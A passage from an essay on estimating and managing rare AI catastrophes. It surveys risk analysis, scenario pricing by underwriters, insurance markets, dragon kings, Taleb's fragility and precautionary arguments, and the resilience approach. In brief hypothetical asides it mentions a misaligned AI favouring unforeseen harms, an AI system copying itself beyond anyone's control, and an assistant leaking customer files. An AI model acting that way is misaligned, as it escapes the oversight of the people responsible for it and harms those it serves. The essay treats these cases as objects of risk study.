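One of her examples is the Fukushima nuclear plant. Its designers ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves like those of March 2011. Two such waves in the 1,142 years before the accident suggest roughly one every 570 years, or about a 7% chance during 40 years of operation. Two events are far too few to estimate the rate reliably, but even one was enough to include such a wave among the known hazards.

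When a whole system lacks reliable statistics, Paté-Cornell borrows a method from engineering. The analyst works out how the parts of the system depend on one another, estimates how likely each is to fail, and combines the results. The dependencies can matter more than the individual probabilities.

Claims Journal (2012) cites the Deepwater Horizon accident, an oil-rig blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, as a case where safety measures came only after the disaster. According to the Norwegian report, a blowout is an obvious event to include in a risk analysis, but the combination of failures behind this one was a surprise. People misjudged pressure tests and missed data showing that fluid was entering the well. The system for diverting gas was then overwhelmed, and the valve that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well failed. If each of these four failures had a 1% chance and they were independent,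 all four would happen together in one operation in 100 million. If bad management instead made each later failure 30% likely once the earlier ones had happened, the chance would rise to about one in 3,700.

But Paté-Cornell's examples benefit from hindsight. After a disaster, investigators search the past for warnings and usually find some, but they seldom count similar warnings that led to nothing. If a firm logs 200 unusual incidents a year and one precedes a disaster, that one will look like an obvious warning afterwards, even if the other 199 looked the same. Paté-Cornell says that risk analysis gives the probabilities of scenarios rather than predicting events, so 200 ambiguous incidents could still justify a cheap precaution.

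Her method is also harder to apply to AI. She recommends analysis "anchored in history and fundamental knowledge", and we have little of either for AI. There is no thousand-year record of AI failures, and engineers understand pumps and valves much better than the inner workings of an AI model.

### Misjudged events in an unchanging world

Even a complete list of possible events does not protect people who misjudge the events on it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, challenge the common assumption in machine learning that black swans come from changing environments. They argue that black swans can also arise in a world whose rules never change, if people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

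They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who makes a series of choices. It specifies the situations she can be in (called states), the actions open to her, the chance that each action leads to each state, and the reward for each action in each state. Lee and colleagues compare three versions:

- The ground-truth model describes the world as it is.
- The human model has the same states and actions, but its probabilities and rewards are the ones a person perceives.
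- The human-estimation model is what the person works out from experience, which she sees through the same distorted perception.

A state-action pair counts as a black swan if its true reward is much worse than a person thinks, and its true probability is small but she perceives it as zero.

Suppose the assistant sends a customer's files to a stranger in one of every 1,000 requests of a certain type, and each leak eventually costs the company $1 million, or an average of $1,000 per request. The company thinks such leaks are impossible, and staff record each complaint as the customer's typing mistake. Another year of records will not correct the belief, because staff will misread the new cases the same way.

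This is the main theorem in miniature. As experience accumulates, the human-estimation model settles down to the human model, but the value that the human model gives to a course of action can stay wrong. Under certain conditions, the error is at least

k × [(M − B) × p − B × q] × (M − B) × C / M²

Here M is the largest possible loss, and B is the size above which people underestimate a loss by more than C. Each black swan has a probability of at least p but less than q, and k is a positive constant. The formula does not depend on the amount of data, so more data can't remove the error. Better perception can remove it by raising B towards M, because the bound then falls to zero.

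The bound is informative only when the part in square brackets is positive. Suppose the largest possible loss is $100 million, p is 0.5% and q is 1%. B must then be below about $33 million, so people must badly underestimate every loss above a third of the maximum. If B is $40 million, the lower bound on the error is negative, which any error satisfies. The theorem therefore shows nothing about people who misjudge only the most extreme losses.

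Lee and colleagues also find cases where misperception is harmless. In a one-step choice, someone who misjudges the rewards but ranks them correctly still picks the best one. Misjudging probabilities can be more harmful. In their insurance example, a person can pay $15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is $10, so going by averages, she should decline. But she will pay if she treats the 1% as 2%, and she will refuse even a $1 premium if she treats it as zero.

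Their real-world example is less convincing. They say that only investors' perception changed during the 72 hours before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008. But a bank depends on investors' willingness to lend to it, so a change in their perception changes the bank's situation.

The larger limit is that the human model and the ground-truth model share one list of states. Lee and colleagues handle a state that a person can't perceive by adding it to her list with zero probability. But an event that is missing from her list has no probability, not even zero, so she has no judgement to correct. The theorem therefore applies to the events Aven describes as known but dismissed, not to harms that nobody has listed.

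### Inventing catastrophes on purpose

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) address the unlisted harms directly by calling for permanent institutions that imagine possible AI catastrophes and then price them. One of their reasons is what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

They divide events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. The unimagined events are black swans for everybody. Imagining one makes it grey, and the aim is to do this faster than waiting for the events to happen. Each round works as follows:

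1. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a charity.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how often the event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events.
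5. It publishes the story and the new total, and starts another round.

Each story has to specify the people and machines involved, what they do at each step, and the circumstances. Carpenter and colleagues also want stories to include at least one step where a different action would have prevented the loss. In a story about the hospital attack, that step might be the assistant helping someone to map a hospital's network. The company could then decide to suspend accounts that ask for such help. Finding such precautions doesn't depend on the underwriters' numbers, so it is the most secure part of the proposal.

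Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters because frightening stories can distort judgement. Suppose a writer invents a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the underwriters expect it once in 100 years, it adds $100 billion a year to the total, which might persuade a regulator to ban the technology. If they expect it once in 100,000 years, it adds $100 million a year. The safeguard works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers and have some basis for their scepticism. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters who share the writers' anxiety could trigger an unwarranted ban.

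### The price of not speculating

To show what speculation is worth, Carpenter and colleagues model catastrophic losses as arriving at random. In any year, an event has the same chance of occurring whether the last one was a month ago or 40 years ago. When it occurs, its cost is a random draw from some distribution. The average yearly loss is then

λ × ξ

where λ (lambda) is the average number of events a year and ξ (xi) is the average loss per event.

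They compare a team that speculates with an analyst who relies on history and notices an imagined event only with probability π. Relative to the team, the analyst's estimate is off by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the team imagines 20 events and expects each to happen once in 50 years and cause a $10 billion loss. The average loss from each event is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year, so the team counts $4 billion a year for all 20. An analyst who notices a quarter of such events on average would count about five of them, or $1 billion a year, and miss the other $3 billion.

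The analyst also understates how much losses vary from year to year. For random arrivals like these, the variance of the yearly loss is the rate times the sum of the variance and the squared mean of a single loss:

λ × (σ² + ξ²)

where σ² is the variance of a single loss. If the event always costs exactly $10 billion, this is 0.02 × (0 + 10²), or 2 when measured in squared billions of dollars. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about $1.4 billion. An analyst who counts a quarter of such events arrives at a quarter of the variance, and so at half the standard deviation.

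Carpenter and colleagues expect early rounds to add the most. Later rounds add less if other people begin to notice the same dangers on their own. The agency should carry on as long as the next story is worth more than it costs to write and price.

### Weak points in the model

The printed formulas for the variance contradict one another. One can't be right because it leaves the mean unsquared, which makes the result depend on the units. For the $10 billion event, it gives a standard deviation of $447 million if you work in billions of dollars and $14 million if you work in millions. Another makes the analyst's error grow as she notices more events, when it should shrink. These look like slips, and they don't affect the $150 million figure.

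The assumptions about the size of losses are a more serious problem. The model requires a finite average loss, and its proofs use a mathematical tool that exists only if every higher average (of the squared loss, the cubed loss and so on) is also finite. No power law meets that condition, and those with a tail exponent of 1 or less lack even a finite average. Capping losses would make these averages finite, and no real loss is infinite, but the estimate would then depend on the cap. For power-law losses that start at $1 billion and have a tail exponent of 1, the average is $4.7 billion if no loss can exceed $100 billion, and $9.2 billion if the cap is $10 trillion.

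The $150 million is also a difference between two estimates, neither of which is necessarily the true average loss. If the event happens once in 500 years, the true average loss is $20 million a year. The team's estimate of $200 million is then $180 million too high, while the analyst who ignores three-quarters of such events estimates $50 million on average, which is only $30 million too high. The formula therefore shows that speculation raises the estimate, but speculation improves the estimate only if the underwriters' figures are roughly right.

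Nothing in the process tests whether the underwriters' loss figures are accurate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that when no catastrophe has occurred, "there is no reality check". They allow for errors in the figures but assume these average out to zero. Underwriters who read the same stories and use the same software could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

Random arrival is also a doubtful assumption. Carpenter and colleagues point out that real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to power grids and transport can spread to financial markets. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also favour harms that humans have not yet imagined. For that reason, they suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which conflicts with publishing every story.

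The process also does not measure how much remains unimagined. Each new story reduces the number of unimagined events by one, but nobody knows whether ten are left or ten thousand. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate for a living may become overconfident and underestimate how many are left. The Good-Turing estimate could help a little. If independent teams wrote 100 stories and 30 of them each described a catastrophe that appeared in no other story, there would be roughly a 30% chance that the next story would describe a new one. But that estimate reflects how many ideas the writers have left and is of little use for predicting what will actually happen, especially if all the writers have the same blind spots.

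Some critics say that speculating about future AI feeds hype, distracts from present harms and rests on predictions that usually fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* reports these complaints but defends speculation within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand fairly well from what they know now. That range would include the hospital attack, because the assistant and the hospitals exist. It is less clear that it would include the failures of an AI system that nobody can yet describe.

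### The terrorism-insurance precedent

The United States already runs an exercise of this type for terrorism. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme in which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. The Treasury has asked insurers for data every year since 2016, and in recent years it has also asked what they would have to pay after a hypothetical attack. The larger insurers must take part.

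Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (August 2026) proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government set up a similar exercise for AI. They argue that existing war games describe AI disasters but seldom estimate the total losses, while insurers have the staff, software and habits to do so. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. The Treasury can compel insurers to answer, so it gets far more participants than a private exercise could attract. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, by one estimate, while the insurance market Lloyd's had 57 firms in its own scenario exercises in 2023.

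The essay addresses the objection that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would make a single local scenario a poor guide. It answers that an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would cause types of damage that insurers already estimate for other reasons. It adds that people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a thriving industry now covers it.

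The recovery of terrorism insurance is weak evidence for scenario exercises. Insurers returned to the market after the government had promised to pay most of the losses above a threshold, and the data collection began only in 2016, well after that. A firm that knows the most it can lose can sell cover without knowing the odds of an attack.

The precedent also covers only half of what *Dark Speculation* requires. The Treasury mainly asks insurers how much a given attack would cost, rather than how likely it is. Insurers know a good deal about the cost of damaged buildings and interrupted business, but nobody knows as much about how often unprecedented attacks will happen. If insurers agree that an AI disaster would cost $10 billion, but their estimates of its frequency range from once in 50 years to once in 5,000, the average yearly loss is anywhere from $2 million to $200 million. An exercise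 limited to costs would still show an insurer or a government whether it could pay.

### How insurers treat AI losses now

Insurers have found AI hard to price. An insurer that can't price a loss can exclude it from its policies, limit how much it will pay, or refuse to sell cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes part of the problem to missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. According to EconoFact, the largest AI companies are struggling to buy all the insurance they want, while lawsuits against the industry accumulate. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million.

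If underwriters lack the data to price losses that everybody can describe, such as a crash or a lawsuit, their figures for a newly imagined catastrophe deserve little confidence. But a refusal to insure a risk does not show that it can't be estimated. An insurer might have a fair idea of how often a popular AI model will fail and still decline to cover it, because one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

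CSIS proposes that the government build a database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it. A database would give underwriters real frequencies for common failures, and perhaps some idea of how often small failures grow into large ones. It would help less with harms that have never happened, for which invented scenarios are more useful.

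Insurance might also make AI safer. The Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers want to reduce risks because this makes premiums more affordable and limits claims. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training and monitored how customers drive. But AI insurance may not have this effect. CSIS says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let underwriters make policyholders reduce risk, as well as price it.

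AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but cost them some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. AI developers with poor safety ratings would pay a higher rate. If investors demanded an extra 2% a year to hold a bond that would become worthless in a disaster, they would probably be putting the annual chance of that disaster at about 2% or less. The market would thus produce an estimate of a grey swan's probability, backed by investors' money. However, the contract has to define what counts as a catastrophe, and a narrow definition could leave out a harm that nobody had imagined.

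### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zürich, thinks that warning signs precede some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). He calls them kings because they are larger than the power law for smaller events predicts, much as a king can be richer than the pattern of wealth among his subjects would suggest. The word "dragon" refers to the different mechanism that produces them.

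*Prediction* (2010) presents the idea as a refutation of the claim that black swans dominate most systems. It uses the term "black swan" loosely, for a very large event that follows the same power law as small ones and arrives without warning. Such an event can be of a familiar kind, so the dispute is about whether people can foresee some grey swans.

The argument depends on feedback. Small events stay small because the forces behind them die away. Near a tipping point, each change makes the next one larger, as when falling prices force investors to sell and their sales push prices down further. Sornette says a system approaching such a point can swing faster and faster. If the gaps between successive peaks are 8, 4, 2 and 1 weeks, the pattern converges on a date one week after the last peak. He reports using this method to forecast when materials would break and when financial bubbles would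 end.

Other researchers accept that such outliers exist but doubt that they can be forecast. *Black swans or dragon kings* (2011) tests records of natural disasters, financial crashes and electricity price spikes, and concludes that some events lie outside the power law. But it calls their predictability "controversial" and says that recognising a dragon king is quite different from spotting what will trigger one. Its best evidence for prediction comes from electricity markets, where forecasters can partly anticipate price spikes if they know how much spare generating capacity remains, but in most markets few people have that information.

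Even recognising a dragon king is difficult. Suppose losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. About 3% of records containing 1,000 losses above $1 million would then include a loss above $1 billion by chance, so a loss that large might be a dragon king or might be luck. Sornette gives earthquakes as an example, but *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) says researchers still debate whether earthquakes have genuine dragon kings. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, find clear evidence for them in many systems, but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

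Data on AI catastrophes are even scarcer, so nobody can yet say which losses would be too large to fit the usual pattern. The company could still watch for feedback. For example, if its assistant negotiates with other firms' AI systems, each system's offers might provoke larger ones from the others. The company could monitor the size of the offers and halt trading if the swings accelerated. But it can't do this for a harm it hasn't listed, because it doesn't know which quantity to monitor.

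## The view that exposure matters more than probability

The company with the AI assistant can't watch for a harm it hasn't listed, but it can work out what it would lose if the assistant stopped working, whatever the reason. Some writers therefore think that when nobody can estimate the probability of a shock, decisions should depend on exposure, meaning how much a person, firm or society would lose if the shock came. Taleb is the best known. Others, who work on AI policy, start from a distrust of forecasts but give quite different advice.

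### Fragility

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, describe a thing as fragile if the harm it suffers grows faster than the size of the shock. A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in a single fall. They argue that anything breakable that has lasted must respond to shocks in this way. Close to 8,000 earthquakes below 2 on the Richter scale occur every day, or about 3 million a year. If each one used up a millionth of a cup's strength, the cup would break within about four months.

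When harm grows faster than the shock, variation adds to the average harm. Suppose harm is the square of the load. A steady load of 10 causes 100 units of harm. A load that is 0 half the time and 20 the other half has the same average, but it causes either 0 or 400 units, an average of 200. With squared harm, the average harm is always the square of the average load plus the variance of the load, so a planner who looks only at the average load underestimates the harm whenever the load varies.

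Formally, fragility is how fast bad outcomes beyond some threshold add to the average loss as variation on the bad side increases. Taleb and Douady prove that when the stress comes from outside, this sensitivity goes together with harm that accelerates as the stress grows. You can therefore test for fragility without knowing the probability of any load, by raising and lowering the load by the same amount and checking whether the average harm is greater than the harm at the original load. For example, if the harm is 25 at a load of 5, 100 at 10 and 225 at 15, the average of the harm at 5 and 15 is 125, which is more than 100, so the thing is fragile. Taleb and Douady compare this test to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows that the child is growing.

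Suppose ten hospitals use AI to allocate beds. If the system fails at one hospital, the other nine can take its patients, but this is impossible if it fails at all ten at once. Say the harm in millions of dollars is the square of the number of hospitals hit at once. Ten separate failures then cost $10 million in total, and one failure that hits every hospital costs $100 million. If each system has the same small chance of failing, sharing one system is about ten times as costly on average as having ten independent ones. This is true whether the chance is 1% a year or 0.01%, so the hospitals can choose between the two arrangements without knowing the exact chance.

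They do need to know that the shared system isn't much more reliable than the separate ones. If it fails once a century and each separate system fails once every five years, sharing costs $1 million a year on average and separation costs $2 million. So the method still requires someone to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, though that is often easier than estimating either probability itself.

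Harm also stops accelerating once the thing has broken. A cup that fails at a load of 15 will certainly break under a load of 20, but it has an even chance of surviving if a single coin toss decides between loads of 0 and 40. The argument from survival applies only to things that have survived. An assistant released last month has been through very few shocks, so its short history is little evidence of which ones it can withstand.

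Limiting exposure is attractive for black swans because one loss can have many causes, so a limit on the loss also covers causes that nobody has listed. But the company still has to know what it can lose. If the security team doesn't realise that the sales department has let the assistant sign contracts, it won't test what happens when the assistant signs a thousand bad ones.

### Ruin

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. If the chance of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over five centuries it is less than 1%.

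An average over many players hides this. Suppose many firms follow a strategy that each year has a 99% chance of increasing a firm's capital by 10% and a 1% chance of bankrupting it permanently. Average capital, counting the bankrupt firms as zero, grows by 8.9% a year. After a century it is about 5,000 times its starting level, but 63% of the firms are gone. An investor with a small stake in every firm gets the average, while someone who owns only one firm probably gets nothing. Humanity is in the position of the single-firm owner because it has only one civilisation.

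Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) start from this view in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They point out that taking a tiny risk of ruin can look reasonable each time, even though repeated exposure makes ruin likely. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures is 63%, and it approaches certainty with further exposures. They conclude that people must treat any real risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

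That conclusion holds only if the risk keeps recurring and doesn't fall too fast. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. People disagree about which pattern applies to AI. The total risk could stay small if powerful AI is dangerous mainly while its developers are learning to control it, but the conclusion holds if each new generation of models brings a fresh risk of the same size.

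Taleb and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Any probability of it above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

This argument proves too much, because it makes a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin exactly as bad as an even chance. If every option carries some chance of ruin, it can't rank them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare similar reasoning about human extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The argument from repeated exposure is better, since it uses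 only ordinary probabilities.

### The precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues argue from the risk of ruin that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public as a whole without near-certainty that it is safe. They place the burden of proof on the people who propose the action. Precaution can't wait for evidence of harm because that evidence would arrive too late.

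The rule is narrower than it sounds. It covers only harm that is both systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole system, and irreversible. For everything else they recommend ordinary risk management, in which people weigh costs against benefits. Their examples show where they draw the line:

| Case | Can the harm spread everywhere? | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in small amounts | No. Accidents can be severe, but they are local and well studied | Weigh costs against benefits |
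| Nuclear power in large amounts | Possibly, through a risk nobody has seen | Precaution |
| Genetically modified crops | Yes. They crossbreed with wild plants, and made up almost 90% of US corn in 2014 | Precaution |
| Vaccines, and antibiotics on a limited scale | No | Ordinary risk management |

Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubt about climate models is a reason for more caution, though people who distrust the models often take it as a reason to do nothing. Greater uncertainty about an outcome widens the range of what could happen, and so raises the chance of ruin. This increase is harmless with thin tails, where the chance might rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, but it matters with fat tails, where the chance starts much higher.

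They prefer measures that remove something to measures that add something. A government can put barriers between connected systems to keep a failure local, or stop the activity that creates the danger. They distrust preventive measures that add a new intervention, because its side effects may also be systemic. On that reasoning, a powerful AI system built to guard against other AI systems would be suspect.

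The paper is about crops, but its test gives fairly clear answers for some AI harms. The attack on a hospital chain would be irreversible for the patients who died, but it would not spread to all of humanity, so it calls for ordinary risk management. A fault in a model that thousands of firms use could spread widely, but the firms could switch the model off. An AI system that copied itself beyond anyone's control could meet both conditions. The principle would therefore not restrict the company's assistant, but it would put the burden of proof on whoever trains the most advanced models.

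### Antifragile AI

Taleb calls something antifragile if it gains from shocks. In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that AI safety should aim for antifragility. They say that passing one fixed set of tests proves little, because attackers adapt and conditions change. New ways to bypass a language model's safeguards often appear within days of each update.

Their definition of a black swan is looser than unawareness. Like Lee's earlier work on misjudged events, it compares the world as it is with the world as people perceive it. Roughly, a black swan occurs when a plan that looked good turns out far worse than expected. The formula measures something slightly different, which they call the robustness gap:

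gap = real value of the best plan − real value of the plan that looked best

The formula measures avoidable regret, which only partly overlaps with surprise. Suppose the plan that looked best was expected to earn $10 million but loses $90 million, while the best available plan would have earned $5 million. The gap is $95 million. If every available plan would have lost $90 million, the gap is zero, however much the loss surprised people. If the plan earns the expected $10 million but an overlooked alternative would have earned $200 million, the gap is $190 million, even though there was no disaster.

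Jin and Lee also argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They rely on a theorem that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct false beliefs that make a catastrophically bad plan look best. The theorem doesn't show that anyone holds such beliefs, and someone with accurate beliefs about the same environment would not misjudge the plan.

Another result sets a minimum size for the gap. Suppose people misjudge the value of their chosen plan by at least $100 million and the value of the truly best plan by at most $5 million. Suppose also that the best plan looked at most $10 million worse than the chosen one. The gap is then at least 100 − (5 + 10), or $85 million. The algebra is correct, but the large misjudgement is an assumption, so the result doesn't show how often people make one. The paper also cites some history, which supports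 its claim better. Researchers discovered one type of attack on AI systems after another, and had dismissed several as impractical until somebody demonstrated them.

Under their definition, a system is antifragile if its average gap falls as people update their picture of the world, and fragile if it rises. This differs from Taleb's idea, because the gap could fall through routine corrections without any shock. The average can also keep falling after the gap starts to widen. If the gaps in five successive rounds are 100, 50, 50, 50 and 60, the average still falls in the last round, from 62.5 to 62.

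A harder problem is that nobody can calculate the gap without knowing how the world really works. Jin and Lee let people substitute the best model they can build. But a harm missing from everybody's list is also missing from that model, so the measured gap could shrink to zero while the harm remained.

*White, Grey and Black Swans in AI Risk* makes practical proposals that are more modest than its theory. It recommends that developers keep stress-testing systems after release, in simulations or on a small scale where failures are recoverable, and share what they find in a common register of vulnerabilities. The failures must be recoverable because nobody can learn from a failure that ruins them. The paper accepts that avoiding black swans perfectly is unrealistic, and that there may be no guarantee of steady improvement when conditions are hostile or change fast. Finding methods that reliably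 shrink the gap remains an "open problem".

### Resilience instead of forecasts

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to rely on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover without having predicted it. Their argument starts with the 2024 essay's claim that nobody can justify a probability of AI causing human extinction. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as a car insurer does, or on a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. They think neither exists for AI extinction, which leaves only personal judgements, and these differ by a factor of 100 or more.

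They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or for private decisions, but they do object to using them to justify laws. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a number with no method behind it doesn't provide one. Their claim is narrower than the one Scott Alexander disputes in his defence of such probabilities, and they say they largely agree with him in principle.

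The positive case is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that help with any shock, such as a free press;
- building the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government;
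- defences that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
- measures that spread AI widely, such as openly released models, more competition and several regulators instead of one.

They regard the first three groups as "no regret" policies. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend it, cautiously and with readiness to change course. This is a weak point by their own standard, because the fourth group isn't harmless if their assumptions are wrong, and the decision to pursue it depends on thinking an uncontrollable AI unlikely.

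They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such policies create single points of failure. If most applications run on a few models, one flaw affects all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of one model's weights could also defeat the whole policy.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify restricting what companies can release. The paper argues that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. It also notes that automated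 tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human can match, and that these tools came to be used mainly for defense even though anyone could download them.

The precedent is encouraging but not decisive. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers brought down major websites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the executive. This is a problem for their own proposal too, since governments may not have built the defences by the time a shock comes.

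Their position has since moved closer to that of people who expect dramatic change. In November 2026 they started a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. The announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), plots views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow its effects. STABL aims to take both seriously, and it plans to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks. Others now make related arguments, including Jackson (2026) on national strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) on US infrastructure in *Load-Bearing*.

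### One premise, opposite policies

Precaution and resilience both start from the premise that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They also support some of the same policies. Taleb and colleagues use the Irish potato famine to illustrate the danger of relying on a single crop, and Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point with Windows. But the two approaches differ on who should have powerful AI. Taleb and colleagues don't discuss AI, so the middle column is an extension of their test to AI.

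| Proposal | Precaution against ruin | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights of a very capable model | Forbid it until safety is nearly certain, because nobody can recall the copies | Allow it cautiously, so that defenders have the model too |
| Require a licence to build powerful AI | Support it, because developers would have to prove safety | Oppose it, because it concentrates the market |
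| Reduce dependence on any single model | Support it | Support it |

The disagreement is about whether the worst outcome is recoverable. Resilience depends on there being survivors who can recover. Better backups would reduce the damage if an openly released model helped criminals to shut down hospitals for a week, but they would be useless if it led to human extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would fail within months anyway, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. That is a good reason to build resilience, but restrictions could still be worthwhile if people used the extra months to prepare.

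The shared premise also makes it hard for either side to be confident. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 essay asserts that restricting AI development is likely to increase extinction risk. A reader's comment below it objects that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policy raises it.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

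The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes a simpler objection to the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he argues that its strong form is "literally paralyzing" because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create some risk. A rule against creating risks therefore forbids every option. For example, delaying a medical AI avoids the harm it might do, but patients it might have saved could die.

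Taleb and colleagues call this the paralysis fallacy. They say that people cross roads every day, but not blindfolded, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. Their principle doesn't apply to crossing roads or to most medicines. This is a fair answer to the objection as Sunstein states it. His *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, says the strong version of the precautionary principle he attacks isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, whereas Taleb and colleagues' version applies only to ruin.

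The answer doesn't work when ruin is possible on both sides. Suppose that developing an advanced AI carries a one-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation, and that without it there is a one-in-500 chance that an engineered pandemic does so. The principle forbids developing the AI, but it offers no way to accept the pandemic risk either. Defenders of genetically modified crops raise a milder version of this problem when they point to famine. Taleb and colleagues reply that the world can reduce hunger by simpler means, such as burning less corn as fuel, and that adding a systemic risk to solve a lesser problem is like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The strength of this reply depends on how well the simpler means would work.

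In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. This would settle the pandemic example with simple arithmetic if anyone knew the two probabilities. But people turned to exposure because they didn't know such probabilities, and Sunstein's alternative doesn't solve that problem.

### Whether "systemic" brings probability back

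Taleb and colleagues say their method "relies on probability theory without computing probabilities". An analyst using it looks at how a system is connected and asks whether harm could spread through all of it. She doesn't need to know what the harm is or how likely it is to start.

Critics can answer that almost anything could, in principle, spread through everything, so deciding which possibilities to take seriously is itself a judgement of probability. Potatoes and tomatoes also spread across the world, but Taleb and colleagues exempt them because farmers developed them gradually and any harmful variety would probably have died out locally. They dismiss the idea that scratching your nose could end life on Earth because nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. Both arguments are sensible, and both are about likelihood. The word "suspected" in the principle also depends on likelihood,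 since it excludes harms that nobody has good reason to expect.

Whether harm is local or systemic can also depend on a number that is hard to measure. Suppose a fault in one firm's AI agent spreads to other firms' agents, and each affected agent passes it on to r others on average. If r is below 1, the fault affects an average of 1/(1 − r) agents, which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is above 1, the fault may reach nearly every connected agent. An analyst therefore can't say whether the harm is local if r could be either 0.95 or 1.05.

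The best defence of this view is that many cases are clear-cut. A coffee machine's software can't infect a power grid that it has no connection to, and an analyst can check for a connection without estimating anything. Where r is plainly above 1, a barrier that lowers it to 0.5 helps against every fault that would spread this way, including ones nobody has thought of. So the method doesn't need the probability that a fault will start, which is usually the hardest one to estimate, but it often needs a rough estimate of how far the fault would spread.

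### The cost of guarding against everything

Limiting exposure costs money, and without probabilities it is hard to know where to stop. Suppose the company finds twenty separate ways to lose $500 million, and a safeguard against each would cost $3 million a year. Buying them all would cost $60 million a year, but the company can afford only $15 million. Every loss is the same size, so exposure alone can't determine which five to guard against.

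Taleb and colleagues would say that their principle doesn't apply, because the bankruptcy of one company isn't the ruin of society. Kapoor and Narayanan would favour safeguards that work against many causes at once. If limiting what the assistant can do without human approval cost $6 million and covered eight of the twenty losses, it would be a better purchase than two single safeguards for the same money. The budget would then cover more losses, but not all of them.

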